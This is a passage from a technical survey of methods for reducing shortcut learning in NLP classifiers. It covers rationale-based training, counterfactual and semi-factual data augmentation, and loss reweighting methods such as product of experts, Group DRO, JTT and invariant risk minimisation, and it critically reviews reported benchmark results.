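Here *r̂*ₜ is the model's score for token *t*, *r*ₜ is 1 if a person marked the token and 0 if not, and *n* is the number of tokens. If the marks for "a truly wonderful film" are 0, 1, 1, 0 and the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4, the average absolute difference is 0.35. This version is stricter because it trains the model to raise its scores for marked words as well as lower them for the others.

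### Accuracy on new data

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on brief film reviews from SST with human rationales, then tested it on three other sets of reviews. The table shows the average accuracy over three training runs.

| Scores compared with the human rationale | SST (%) | Amazon (%) | Yelp (%) | Long film reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
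| Gradient times input | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Attention in the last layer | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |

In-distribution accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on the long film reviews rose by about six points. This gain is uncertain because the baseline's accuracy on those reviews varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, repeated the comparison with the same model type, training data and penalty, but with 15 runs. On the long film reviews, applying the penalty to attention raised the F1 score by 2.1 points, while applying it to gradient times input raised it by only 0.1. Much of the gain in average F1 came from fewer runs generalising badly.

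Joshi, Chan and colleagues also trained models on SNLI with human rationales and tested them on MNLI, where the best penalty raised F1 from 46.2 to 55.3. But the baseline was very weak. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) reports an F1 of 74.8 on MNLI for a model trained on the same SNLI data without human rationales.

### How many annotations it takes

Joshi, Chan and colleagues found that rationales for 5% of the training reviews could give about the same accuracy as rationales for all of them. With 5%, accuracy was 92.4% on Amazon, 94.3% on Yelp and 96.5% on long film reviews. They chose the reviews in which even the standard model's highest token scores were low. When they chose the 5% at random instead, accuracy on the long film reviews was 92.4%.

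More annotation did not reliably help. With rationales for a random 15% of reviews, accuracy on the long film reviews fell to 86.2%, lower than with standard training. This is probably noise from having only three runs, since there is no obvious reason why 15% should be worse than both 5% and none. On separate template-based tests of skills such as handling negation, models did better than standard training only when they had all the rationales.

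Human rationales may not be necessary for sentiment classification. When Joshi, Chan and colleagues instead used published lists of sentiment words to mark the text, models trained with the gradient-based penalty scored 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews. A word list takes almost no effort to apply, but few tasks have one as good as those for sentiment.

In the same study, annotators took 110 seconds to mark a rationale for a review with a known label and 141 seconds to label a new review. On average, 30 minutes of marking rationales helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling, which helped very little. On pairs of original and edited IMDB reviews, the model classified both versions correctly 71.8% of the time with no extra annotation, 72.2% after 30 minutes of rationales and 71.6% after 24 hours of labels. After 48 hours, the figure was 77.1% with labels and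 73.4% with rationales.

### Satisfying the penalty without changing the evidence

The penalty is computed from the model's explanation, so training can reduce it by changing the explanation without changing what the prediction depends on. Suppose a model relies on "Spielberg" and the penalty applies to attention in the last layer. Earlier layers can copy information from "Spielberg" into the vector for "wonderful". The last layer can then put all its attention on "wonderful", the word marked in the human rationale, while the prediction still depends on "Spielberg".

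Ferreira and colleagues looked for this by measuring token importance with methods the penalty did not use. One of these, DecompX, follows each token's contribution through all the layers. They also trained models under a strict limit on the explanation penalty, which forced the penalised scores to match the human rationales closely. In the table, agreement with those rationales is the area under the ROC curve on SST, multiplied by 100, so random scores would get 50. Attention rollout combines attention from all layers.

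| Penalised scores | Agreement, penalised scores | Agreement, DecompX | F1, long film reviews | F1, Yelp | F1, IMDB | F1, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Last-layer attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Last-layer attention, strict | 87.6 | 56.8 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Attention rollout | 28.7 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
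| Attention rollout, strict | 89.1 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Gradient times input | 53.8 | 57.6 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Gradient times input, strict | 81.5 | 64.8 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

With the ordinary penalty on last-layer attention, agreement rose from 35.6 to 78.6 for the attention scores but stayed the same for DecompX. The model seems to have learned to give the right words more attention in the last layer without relying on them more. Rollout and gradients depend on every layer, so it is harder to raise their agreement in this way, and the ordinary penalty barely changed them.

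Only the strict limits on rollout and gradients clearly made the models rely more on the marked words, and the models trained under those limits did worse on all four new datasets. The small gains from the ordinary penalty therefore probably come from something other than better use of evidence.

These results do not show that relying on the right words is harmful in general. The SST rationales came from a heuristic, which may have missed useful evidence. SST also has no well-known shortcut for the penalty to remove, and the patterns UNMASK found there were ordinary sentiment words. A dataset with a strong, known shortcut would be a better test.

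### Adding faithfulness or reading times

Some methods also train the explanation to be faithful, which should make it harder to reduce the penalty by changing only the explanation. *UNIREX* (2021) trains a second network to score the tokens, with separate loss terms for faithfulness, agreement with human rationales and accuracy. Joshi, Chan and colleagues left out the faithfulness term to save computation, and their version often did worse than standard training.

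REFER's second network selects the highest-scoring words. The classifier still sees the whole text, but training also requires the selected words to be enough for the prediction and the remaining words to be much less useful. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained it on SNLI with and without the explanation terms.

| Measure | Without explanation terms | With explanation terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale F1 on SNLI | 25.4 | 79.2 |
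| Sufficiency on HANS (lower is better) | 0.305 | 0.071 |
| Accuracy on SNLI (%) | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| Accuracy on MNLI (%) | 74.7 | 74.1 |
| Accuracy on HANS (%) | 67.1 | 66.1 |

The rationales improved greatly and accuracy fell slightly, although the paper's abstract reports better accuracy on out-of-distribution data. Part of the reason may be that marked words are a poor way to teach a model not to use word overlap, since people would often mark the overlapping words.

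*HuaSLIM* (Ren and Xiong, 2023) uses reading times instead of marked words. It uses EZ-Reader, a computer model of eye movements, to estimate how long a person would look at each word, and trains the classifier's attention to match these times. Words that the classifier associates strongly with a label but readers would pass over quickly count as likely shortcuts. The method then softens the training targets for examples that contain many of them.

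HuaSLIM raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 70.1% and slightly improved its accuracy on MNLI. Most of the HANS gain came from the softened targets, a change to the training objective covered in the next section. HANS accuracy fell to 64.2% without them, but only to 68.9% without the attention loss. The attention loss's small contribution is not surprising, since the time a person spends on a word depends partly on how rare or predictable the word is, which has little to do with the label.

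### Edits that reverse the label

Annotators can also edit a text instead of marking words in it. They make the smallest change that reverses the correct label, and developers train on both versions. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced this approach, called counterfactually augmented data, in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019).

The review "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific" has a positive smell label. If an annotator changes "great" to "awful" and leaves the taste comment alone, the smell label becomes negative. "It tastes terrific" then appears once with each label, while the smell comment matches the label in both versions.

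The same happens across a dataset. Suppose 100 reviews praise the taste and 80 of them have a positive smell label. Editing the smell comments in all 100 to reverse the label adds 80 negative examples and 20 positive ones. The combined set then has 200 reviews that praise the taste, 100 of them positive, so taste no longer predicts the label.

Kaushik and colleagues had people edit premises or hypotheses from SNLI. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 69% on SNLI, but only 44% when trained on the combined original and edited data. The next table shows the accuracy of models that saw both the premise and the hypothesis.

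| Training data | Original test pairs (%) | Edited test pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2 | 49.6 |
| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 64.3 |

Training on a mix of 8,300 original and edited examples gave better results on edited test pairs than training on 500,000 original examples. But the same process produced the edited training and test pairs, so this advantage may not carry over to other data.

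*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tests whether training on edited examples helps models generalise to natural language inference data from other sources. Adding edited pairs improved generalisation, but adding a similar number of ordinary pairs worked just as well. The edited pairs could also make models less robust on difficult test examples. If editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, there is no clear reason to pay for edits as training data.

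### What the editors leave alone

Joshi and He's explanation, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), is that edits help a model find the features people changed but can stop it from learning genuine features people left alone. Edits can also strengthen other shortcuts.

Editing removes the taste shortcut because the text left unchanged appears equally often with both labels, but the model can stop using genuine features for the same reason. Suppose annotators turn negative film reviews into positive ones by changing "awful" to "superb" but leave in "I checked my watch twice". The model learns to ignore that sentence, even though it is good evidence of a negative review.

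Annotators' editing habits can also strengthen a shortcut. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "not" and 60 of them are contradictions. Annotators then turn another 100 entailed hypotheses into contradictions, 50 of them by adding "not". The share of hypotheses with "not" that are contradictions rises from 60% to 73% (110 of 150).

More varied edits should reduce both problems. In the SNLI study, the benefit of adding edited pairs coincided with an increase in the variety of word sequences. Asking annotators to change every piece of evidence in a text would help too, but it would take longer.

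### Keeping the rationale and changing the rest

A semi-factual example keeps the label and the evidence for it but changes other words. In *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) had people mark rationales in IMDB reviews. They then used a language model to make several versions of each review, replacing 5% of the unmarked words with plausible alternatives each time.

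In a second step, people checked the phrases that most affected the trained model's predictions. If the model relied on the title "Soylent Green", for example, new copies of the review replaced the title with phrases such as "Gang Orange". If the model missed a genuine reason, the sentence containing it became a new training example. The table shows RoBERTa's average accuracy on tweets and three sets of reviews.

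| Training data | Tweets (%) | SST-2 (%) | Yelp (%) | Amazon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 77.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 89.6 |
| 50 reviews, 350 copies with any words replaced | 79.2 | 78.9 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| 50 reviews, 350 semi-factual copies | 80.5 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| 100 reviews, 700 examples from the second step | 80.3 | 82.4 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| 1,707 reviews | 71.2 | 80.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
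| 1,707 reviews, 1,707 counterfactuals by people | 70.0 | 80.3 | 91.9 | 90.5 |

Protecting the rationale while replacing other words improved accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 points over replacing words anywhere in the review. On tweets, 50 unedited reviews already beat the full dataset of 1,707 by six points, so semi-factuals explain little of the large advantage over the full dataset. Adding counterfactuals written by people to the full dataset improved accuracy very little, and accuracy on Yelp fell.

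Lu and colleagues calculate that their approach is about 28 times as efficient as writing counterfactuals by hand. Most of that gain comes from using 100 reviews instead of 1,707. Marking a rationale was only about 1.6 times as fast as writing a counterfactual, at 184 seconds compared with 300.

Semi-factuals also do less than counterfactuals to weaken a spurious correlation. If nine of ten reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, adding copies with his name replaced does not change that proportion among the reviews that still mention him. The copies pair other names with the same opinions and labels, but "Spielberg" still predicts a positive label. Adding a counterfactual for each review would bring the proportion to one half.

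### Automatic counterfactuals for rationale models

In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, Plyler, Green and Chi (2022) produce counterfactuals without human help. They first train an ordinary generator and predictor. A language model then replaces each selected rationale with text for the opposite label. Finally, they train a new generator and predictor on both the original and edited reviews.

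The first generator will sometimes select the wrong passage. Suppose this happens in a share α of reviews, half of all labels are positive, and the smell and palate passages predict the smell label correctly with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. In the combined data, these become

smell: 0.5α + (1 − α)*p*₁

palate: 0.5(1 − α) + α*p*₂

If both probabilities start at 0.75 and α is 0.2, the probability for smell falls to 0.70 and the one for palate to 0.55. If α is 0.5, both fall to 0.625, and the edits do not help to tell the passages apart.

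Plyler and colleagues conclude that the method can tolerate more errors when the spurious text is the better predictor, because that text then has more information to lose. But the spurious text can lose more information and still be the better predictor. If palate starts at 0.90 and smell at 0.75, an α of 0.5 leaves palate at 0.70 and smell at 0.625, so the new generator would still select palate. Smell becomes the better predictor only if α is below about 0.38, and a generator trained on such data is likely to make more errors than that.

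The method usually improved the rationales. The table gives the percentage of selected words that annotators also marked, and the accuracy on held-out data. The "decorrelated" beer data contain fewer reviews in which the aspects agree.

| Task | Precision, original data (%) | Precision, with edits (%) | Accuracy, original data (%) | Accuracy, with edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel location | 26.1 | 39.8 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
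| Beer appearance | 56.3 | 67.8 | 76.4 | 73.3 |
| Beer smell | 45.4 | 61.8 | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| Beer palate | 35.0 | 41.2 | 82.7 | 80.7 |
| Beer appearance, decorrelated | 86.9 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
| Beer smell, decorrelated | 79.7 | 86.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Beer palate, decorrelated | 46.4 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 76.8 |

Rewriting the rationales without changing the label lowered precision on all three correlated beer tasks, so the gains there did not come simply from having more data. Precision also varied between runs, by up to 17 points for the basic method on correlated data. Plyler and colleagues did not test whether the new models were more accurate on data from another source.

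The edits were imperfect. In one review, the language model replaced a description of a weak smell with "caramel malt and toffee dominate the nose", but left in a statement that there was not much to pick out. The inserted text was also less varied than the original rationales. Training rewarded the language model for changing the first predictor's decision, so the model could have learned to insert that predictor's shortcuts.

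### Edits by larger language models

Larger language models can make broader changes than swapping a few words. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a model rewrite more of each review while steering it towards the opposite sentiment. Training on the rewritten reviews improved accuracy both in and out of distribution, and in some settings worked better than training on counterfactuals written by people. This fits Joshi and He's argument that edits need more variety.

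However, machine-written edits contain more errors. *CORE* (2022), which retrieves related text and uses it to guide the edits, describes its data as noisier than human-supervised data. GPT-4o's edits for UNMASK also accidentally changed the correct label in a few cases.

The savings are still large. Lu and colleagues report that paying people to revise 2,500 reviews cost more than $10,000, or over $4 each, whereas a complete UNMASK run on MNLI, including the edits, cost about $10. Those edits were used to diagnose a classifier, so they provide evidence about price and error rates but not about gains from training.

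When a model writes the edits, repetition may be a bigger problem than wrong labels. The model could create a new shortcut by overusing certain phrases, as GPT-4 did when it wrote hypotheses for Proebsting and Poliak. Developers can check for this before training by running a partial-input baseline on the edited data and counting how often words appear.

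## Changing the training objective to reduce shortcut use

A developer can also leave the texts as they are and change the training loss so that examples on which a shortcut fails count more. The choice of method depends on what information the developer has. Some methods require knowing the shortcut, some require a group label for every example, and some require data from several environments. A few require none of these.

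### A known shortcut

A developer who knows the shortcut can use a product of experts. This starts with a small bias-only model that sees nothing but the shortcut, such as whether a hypothesis contains a negation. The main model then trains alongside it. For each label, the method multiplies the probability *p*ᵦ from the bias-only model by the probability *p*ₘ from the main model and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

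*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ᵦ(*y* | *x*) · *p*ₘ(*y* | *x*) / Σ *p*ᵦ(*k* | *x*) · *p*ₘ(*k* | *x*), summed over all labels *k*

The loss is the negative logarithm of this combined probability for the correct label. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model and uses the main model.

Suppose the main model gives each of two possible labels a probability of 0.5 for an example. Its loss then depends on how well the shortcut works for that example.

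| Bias-only probability of the correct label | Combined probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Without the bias-only model, the loss would be 0.69 in every row. With it, the loss is already low on examples that the shortcut gets right, so training the main model on them can reduce it only slightly. The gradient with respect to the main model's log-odds has a magnitude of 1 minus the combined probability, so it is 19 times as large for an example in the last row as for one in the first.

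In the 90/80 example, the best log-odds were 2.20*s* for the shortcut plus 1.39*g* for the genuine signal. The bias-only model supplies 2.20*s*, so the main model does best by learning the remaining 1.39*g*. Used alone, the main model is then 80% accurate whether or not the shortcut's link to the label reverses. The two terms separate cleanly because the signals' errors are independent given the label, which is rarely quite true of real text.

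### Labelled groups

Other methods require the group (combination of label and attribute) of each training example. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, list the group sizes in a version of MNLI. Of its 68,897 entailment pairs, 67,376 are without negation and only 1,521 are with it. A model can learn from these 1,521 pairs that "not" does not rule out entailment, but they make up 0.7% of the training data.

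The simplest remedy is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's share of the examples with the same label. Pairs with a negation make up 2.2% of the entailment pairs, so each gets a weight of about 45, while the others get a weight of 1.02. The two groups then have equal total weight in the loss.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

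min over *f* of max over *g* of (1/*n*₉) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), summed over the *n*₉ examples in group *g*

Suppose a smell classifier has an average loss of 0.1 on 900 reviews where the palate and smell comments agree, and average losses of 0.9 and 1.2 on two groups of 50 reviews where they disagree. A change to the network would lower the 1.2 to 0.6 but raise the 0.1 to 0.2. Standard training would not make this change, because the overall average would rise from 0.195 to 0.255. Group DRO would make it, because the highest group loss would fall from 1.2 to 0.9.

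Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a classifier as usual, then retrains only the last layer on a smaller dataset in which all groups are the same size. It relies on the finding that standard training often produces good internal representations of the genuine features, even when the last layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones.

Zhou and Zhu quote results for Group DRO and DFR from an earlier paper. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy was 67.9% with standard training, 77.7% with Group DRO and 74.7% with DFR. On CivilComments, both methods raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to about 70%, but average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 88.9% with Group DRO and 87.2% with DFR.

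### No labels for the shortcut or the groups

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a model's mistakes in place of group labels. It trains a first model as usual, collects the training examples this model misclassifies, and trains a second model with more weight on those examples.

In the 90/80 example, the first model follows the shortcut and misclassifies 100 of 1,000 texts. If each misclassified text counts nine times, those 100 texts have a total weight of 900, equal to that of the 900 texts where the shortcut is right. The shortcut then no longer predicts the label, while the genuine signal is still right 80% of the time. But if each misclassified text counts 20 times, the shortcut is wrong in 69% of the weighted data, and the second model will start to use it as evidence for the opposite label.

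Zhou and Zhu show that JTT is a form of inverse weighting that uses the first model's mistakes as a rough estimate of the groups. Their own method, CCR, uses a similar estimate to retrain the last layer. It also trains the layer to rely on features whose removal would change the prediction. CCR reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% on MNLI and 70.7% on CivilComments, compared with 72.6% and 69.3% for JTT. Zhou and Zhu ran each of their own experiments only once, so the 1.4-point difference on CivilComments may be noise.

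Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, also start from a model's mistakes but change the training examples' internal representations instead of their weights. Their method, InterpoLL, first trains a very small version of BERT. The examples this model gets right are the "majority", and those it gets wrong are the "minority". Whenever the main classifier trains on a majority example *x*ᵢ, the method mixes in a random minority example *x*ⱼ with the same label:

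*z*ᵢ = (1 − λ) · enc(*x*ᵢ) + λ · enc(*x*ⱼ)

Here enc(*x*) is the vector the encoder produces for a text, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The classifier then predicts the label from *z*ᵢ.

Suppose one coordinate of the vector records word overlap and another records whether the premise supports the hypothesis. A typical entailment pair has the values (1, 1), and an entailment pair with little overlap has (−1, 1). Mixing them with λ = 0.25 gives (0.5, 1), which halves the overlap signal and leaves the support signal unchanged.

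Korakakis and colleagues used BERT to compare InterpoLL with the other methods and averaged the results over five runs. In the table, minority accuracy measures performance on the comments where the shortcut fails.

| Method | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | CivilComments, average (%) | CivilComments, minority (%) | Training time on MNLI (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.9 | 62.4 | 85.2 | 63.5 | 4 |
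| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 83.8 | 69.6 | 6 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 69.5 | – |
| DFR | 84.4 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 69.8 | 4 |
| JTT | 84.1 | 71.8 | 83.9 | 69.9 | 8 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 84.7 | 73.9 | 5 |

InterpoLL also improved larger models. On HANS, the accuracy of RoBERTa-large rose from 74.7% to 80.1%, and that of T5-3B, which has three billion parameters, rose from 78.9% to 84.5%. Mixing random pairs of examples, an older technique called mixup, raised BERT's HANS accuracy to only 69.3%, so the choice of examples matters.

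Korakakis and colleagues' claim that InterpoLL removes shortcuts from the model's representations is less certain. They measured how easily another model could recover the word-overlap feature from those representations. The score was 2.9 with standard training and 2.7 with InterpoLL, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. It rose to 3.9 with a product of experts, even though that model did better on HANS than the standard one, so a model can evidently rely less on a shortcut while still representing it clearly.

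Another result reported for InterpoLL is hard to believe. When 5% of the MNLI training examples were deliberately mislabelled, accuracy with standard training fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, although neural networks usually tolerate far more label noise than that. InterpoLL's accuracy was 64.8%, but the experiment needs to be repeated to test the claim that the method is especially robust to noise.

### Masking influential words

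Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, try to find the shortcut words automatically. They train an ordinary classifier and use integrated gradients to select the three most influential tokens in each text. A small bias-only network then predicts the label from those tokens alone. The more confident it is, the more likely the method is to mask the tokens in a copy of the text. The final classifier learns to predict the label and to give the original and the copy similar predictions:

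*L* = prediction error + λ · *D*(*p*(original), *p*(copy))

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ.

Li and colleagues mask influential words in only some texts because these words are often genuine evidence, as "excellent" is in a film review. Masking them in every text gave lower accuracy on both MNLI (83.9% instead of 84.5%) and HANS (67.4% instead of 68.6%).

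The bias-only network is meant to identify texts with strong shortcuts, but it probably measures something other than shortcut strength. It reached 97% accuracy on MNLI examples using three tokens from each, while BERT scores 84.5% on the development data using the whole text. Three words cannot contain enough information for that accuracy, so the tokens' vectors from BERT probably already included information about the rest of the text, and the first classifier had probably trained on the same examples.

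DBR still improved out-of-distribution accuracy, with almost no loss in-distribution. BERT's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.6% on HANS, and from 33.5% to 41.8% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning. Two other methods scored 68.7% and 68.6% on HANS, although Li and colleagues write that DBR beats all the others there. An older reweighting method reached 57.4% on PAWS, but its in-distribution accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 90.7% for DBR.

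### Why the best method changes with the task

Group-based methods usually require people to label the attributes. Ravuru and Srivastava instead used the patterns that UNMASK had found automatically and confirmed with edits. They trained with each method three times on MNLI and CivilComments.

The comparison includes a version of DFR that retrains the whole model, a product of experts that also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label, and LEACE, which erases the directions in the model's vectors that reveal the patterns. The CivilComments columns give worst-group accuracy.

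| Method | HANS, BERT (%) | HANS, RoBERTa (%) | CivilComments, BERT (%) | CivilComments, RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.41 | 74.48 | 58.97 | 55.66 |
| Product of experts | 63.84 | 78.01 | 65.96 | 64.88 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 64.99 | 78.56 | 64.66 | 61.81 |
| DFR, last layer | – | – | 71.84 | 72.12 |
| DFR, whole model | 56.84 | 76.73 | 67.03 | 71.78 |
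| JTT | 58.22 | 72.45 | – | – |
| LEACE | 57.34 | 71.57 | 65.41 | 64.55 |

The weighted product of experts performed best on HANS, where it raised BERT's accuracy by 12.58 points, but it was the weakest of the new methods on CivilComments. Last-layer DFR performed best on CivilComments, but on natural language inference it did no better than standard training, and it lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points.

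Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the structure of the shortcuts. In MNLI, patterns such as word overlap and negation involve all three labels and both sentences, and they think a single retrained layer is too simple to correct for this. In CivilComments, the identity patterns are all associated with the toxic label, and the encoder already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so adjusting the last layer is enough.

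The choice of measure probably matters too. Only 11% of the CivilComments training data is toxic, according to Zhou and Zhu's group sizes. DFR retrains the last layer on groups of equal size, so half of its retraining data is toxic, and the model will label more comments as toxic. This raises the score a lot, because the worst group under standard training is toxic comments that mention Christians. A model that treated identity terms as a sign of toxicity would easily classify those comments correctly. The low score under standard training therefore mainly reflects missed toxic comments rather than the false alarms that make the shortcut harmful.

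Two other results support this reading. When Ravuru and Srivastava built the DFR groups from the ten insults at the top of their single-word ranking, worst-group accuracy still rose from 58.97% to 64.80%, although this varied widely between runs. With the product of experts, UNMASK's patterns gave higher accuracy than simpler pattern sets, including the insult list, on harmless comments about all eight identities, but lower accuracy on toxic ones. UNMASK's patterns seem to have weakened the identity shortcut more, yet worst-group accuracy was 3.38 points lower with them than with the insult list.

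The gain of 12.58 points on HANS is also partly due to a weak baseline. BERT with standard training scored 62.4% in experiments by both Korakakis and colleagues and Li and colleagues, so the 64.99% reached with the method is only slightly better than an ordinary result. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT for at most five passes in batches of 1,024, which is about 1,900 updates, compared with about 61,000 at the more common batch size of 32. Accuracy on HANS keeps rising late in training, so their baseline was probably undertrained. RoBERTa's baseline was normal, so its gain of 4.08 points is a better guide to what the method can do.

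It is also unclear which method works best on natural language inference. In Korakakis and colleagues' comparison, DFR scored higher than the product of experts on HANS, and the two scored almost the same on CivilComments. DFR can also be unstable. With the settings from its original paper, BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 52%, 72% and 80% in three runs, while RoBERTa's was about 87% each time.

Choosing the wrong features can do more damage than choosing the wrong method. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same methods to IMDB reviews, using lists of sentiment words that BERT did not depend on. The product of experts and DFR both left accuracy at 92%, but DFR lowered accuracy on tweets from 79% to 75%. LEACE lowered accuracy on IMDB to 72%, because erasing the directions associated with those words also erased much of the model's information about sentiment.

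### Several environments

A developer who has data from several sources may not need to identify the shortcut at all. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a classifier that is the best possible one in every environment at once. INVRAT applies the same idea to selected text. The usual version for ordinary classifiers minimises

Σ [ *R*ₑ(*f*) + λ · (d*R*ₑ(*w* · *f*)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ], summed over the environments *e*

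where *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e* and *f* is the classifier's output in log-odds. The number *w* scales that output up or down. If making the classifier more or less confident would lower the loss in some environment, the classifier is not the best one there and pays a penalty.

Suppose a marker word agrees with the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in another, while the genuine content is right in 80% of texts in both. A classifier can follow either one with a confidence of 80%, and the total loss is 1.00 in both cases. If a cue is right with probability *p* and the classifier's confidence in it is *q*, the derivative is

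ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) · (*q* − *p*)

For the marker, this gives 0.139 in the first environment, where the classifier is too confident, and −0.139 in the second, where it is not confident enough. The squares add up to 0.038, so with λ at 100 the penalty is 3.8. For the genuine content, *q* equals *p* in both environments, so there is no penalty.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) gave higher accuracy than standard training in all nine tests by Grunenwald and colleagues in which a shortcut's link to the label reversed. Each table cell shows accuracy with standard training first, then with IRM.

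| Source of the correlation | Dataset | In-distribution (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label produces the feature | Book reviews | 81.4 / 75.8 | 11.7 / 67.2 |
| | News articles | 81.0 / 76.9 | 41.7 / 79.8 |
| | Film plots | 81.2 / 79.0 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Common cause | Book reviews | 86.9 / 83.3 | 50.1 / 63.8 |
| | News articles | 86.2 / 74.5 | 24.4 / 69.9 |
| | Film plots | 74.0 / 71.8 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
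| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3 / 78.8 | 54.4 / 72.1 |
| | News articles | 92.6 / 88.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 |
| | Film plots | 79.4 / 71.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 6.9 to 58.1 points and lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Some in-distribution loss is unavoidable because the shortcut helps on data like the training data.

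The results for common causes are less secure than they appear in the table. In an appendix, Grunenwald and colleagues report OOD accuracy from their search for a good value of λ, averaged over different shortcut strengths. In these results, standard training beat IRM in every common-cause test, across all three datasets and all four levels of label noise. On news articles with 20% noise, for example, standard training scored 81.4% and the best version of IRM scored 78.3%. Grunenwald and colleagues nevertheless write that IRM consistently did better.

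### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested IRM on naturally occurring shortcuts. In the biographies, the link between gender and profession held 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and was reversed in the test data. IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%, and accuracy improved for every pair. It helped similar professions most, raising their average from 28.3% to 72.3%. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, accuracy rose from 8.4% to only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

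Actors' names proved harder. Grunenwald and colleagues followed Eshuijs and colleagues' procedure, placing Morgan Freeman's name mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. In the table, overall accuracy covers original reviews, reviews with a helpful name and reviews with a misleading one. The last two columns show how many points accuracy fell when a misleading name was added.

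| Training | Overall accuracy (%) | Drop on negative reviews | Drop on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A stronger penalty at first made the classifier less sensitive to the names, but also less accurate. The average drop was lowest at λ = 100, at 4.9 points, but this average overstates the classifier's robustness. The classifier still lost 14.8 points on negative reviews, and it became more accurate on positive reviews that mentioned Adam Sandler because it had started to treat his name as a sign of a positive review.

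### Limits of invariance

In these experiments, λ ranged from 10, which gave the best overall accuracy with actors' names, to 1,000 for the biographies. For the nine main settings, Grunenwald and colleagues chose 100 because it did well on out-of-distribution data. A developer without data in which the shortcut fails cannot choose λ this way.

Grunenwald and colleagues also froze the language model and trained only one linear layer on top of it. A fully trained network can fit nearly every training example with high confidence. In the formula for the derivative, *p* and *q* are then both close to 1 in every environment, so the penalty almost disappears even if the network uses the shortcut. They acknowledge that IRM may behave differently in fully trained networks. They did not compare it with Group DRO, JTT or other methods.

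IRM can also penalise genuine evidence if the share of each label differs between environments. Suppose a word is nine times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones on two websites. If 10% of comments on the first site are toxic, a comment with that word has a 50% chance of being toxic. If half the comments on the second site are toxic, the chance is 90%. The word is equally strong evidence of toxicity on both sites, but IRM can penalise its use because the best prediction from it differs. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the labels balanced.

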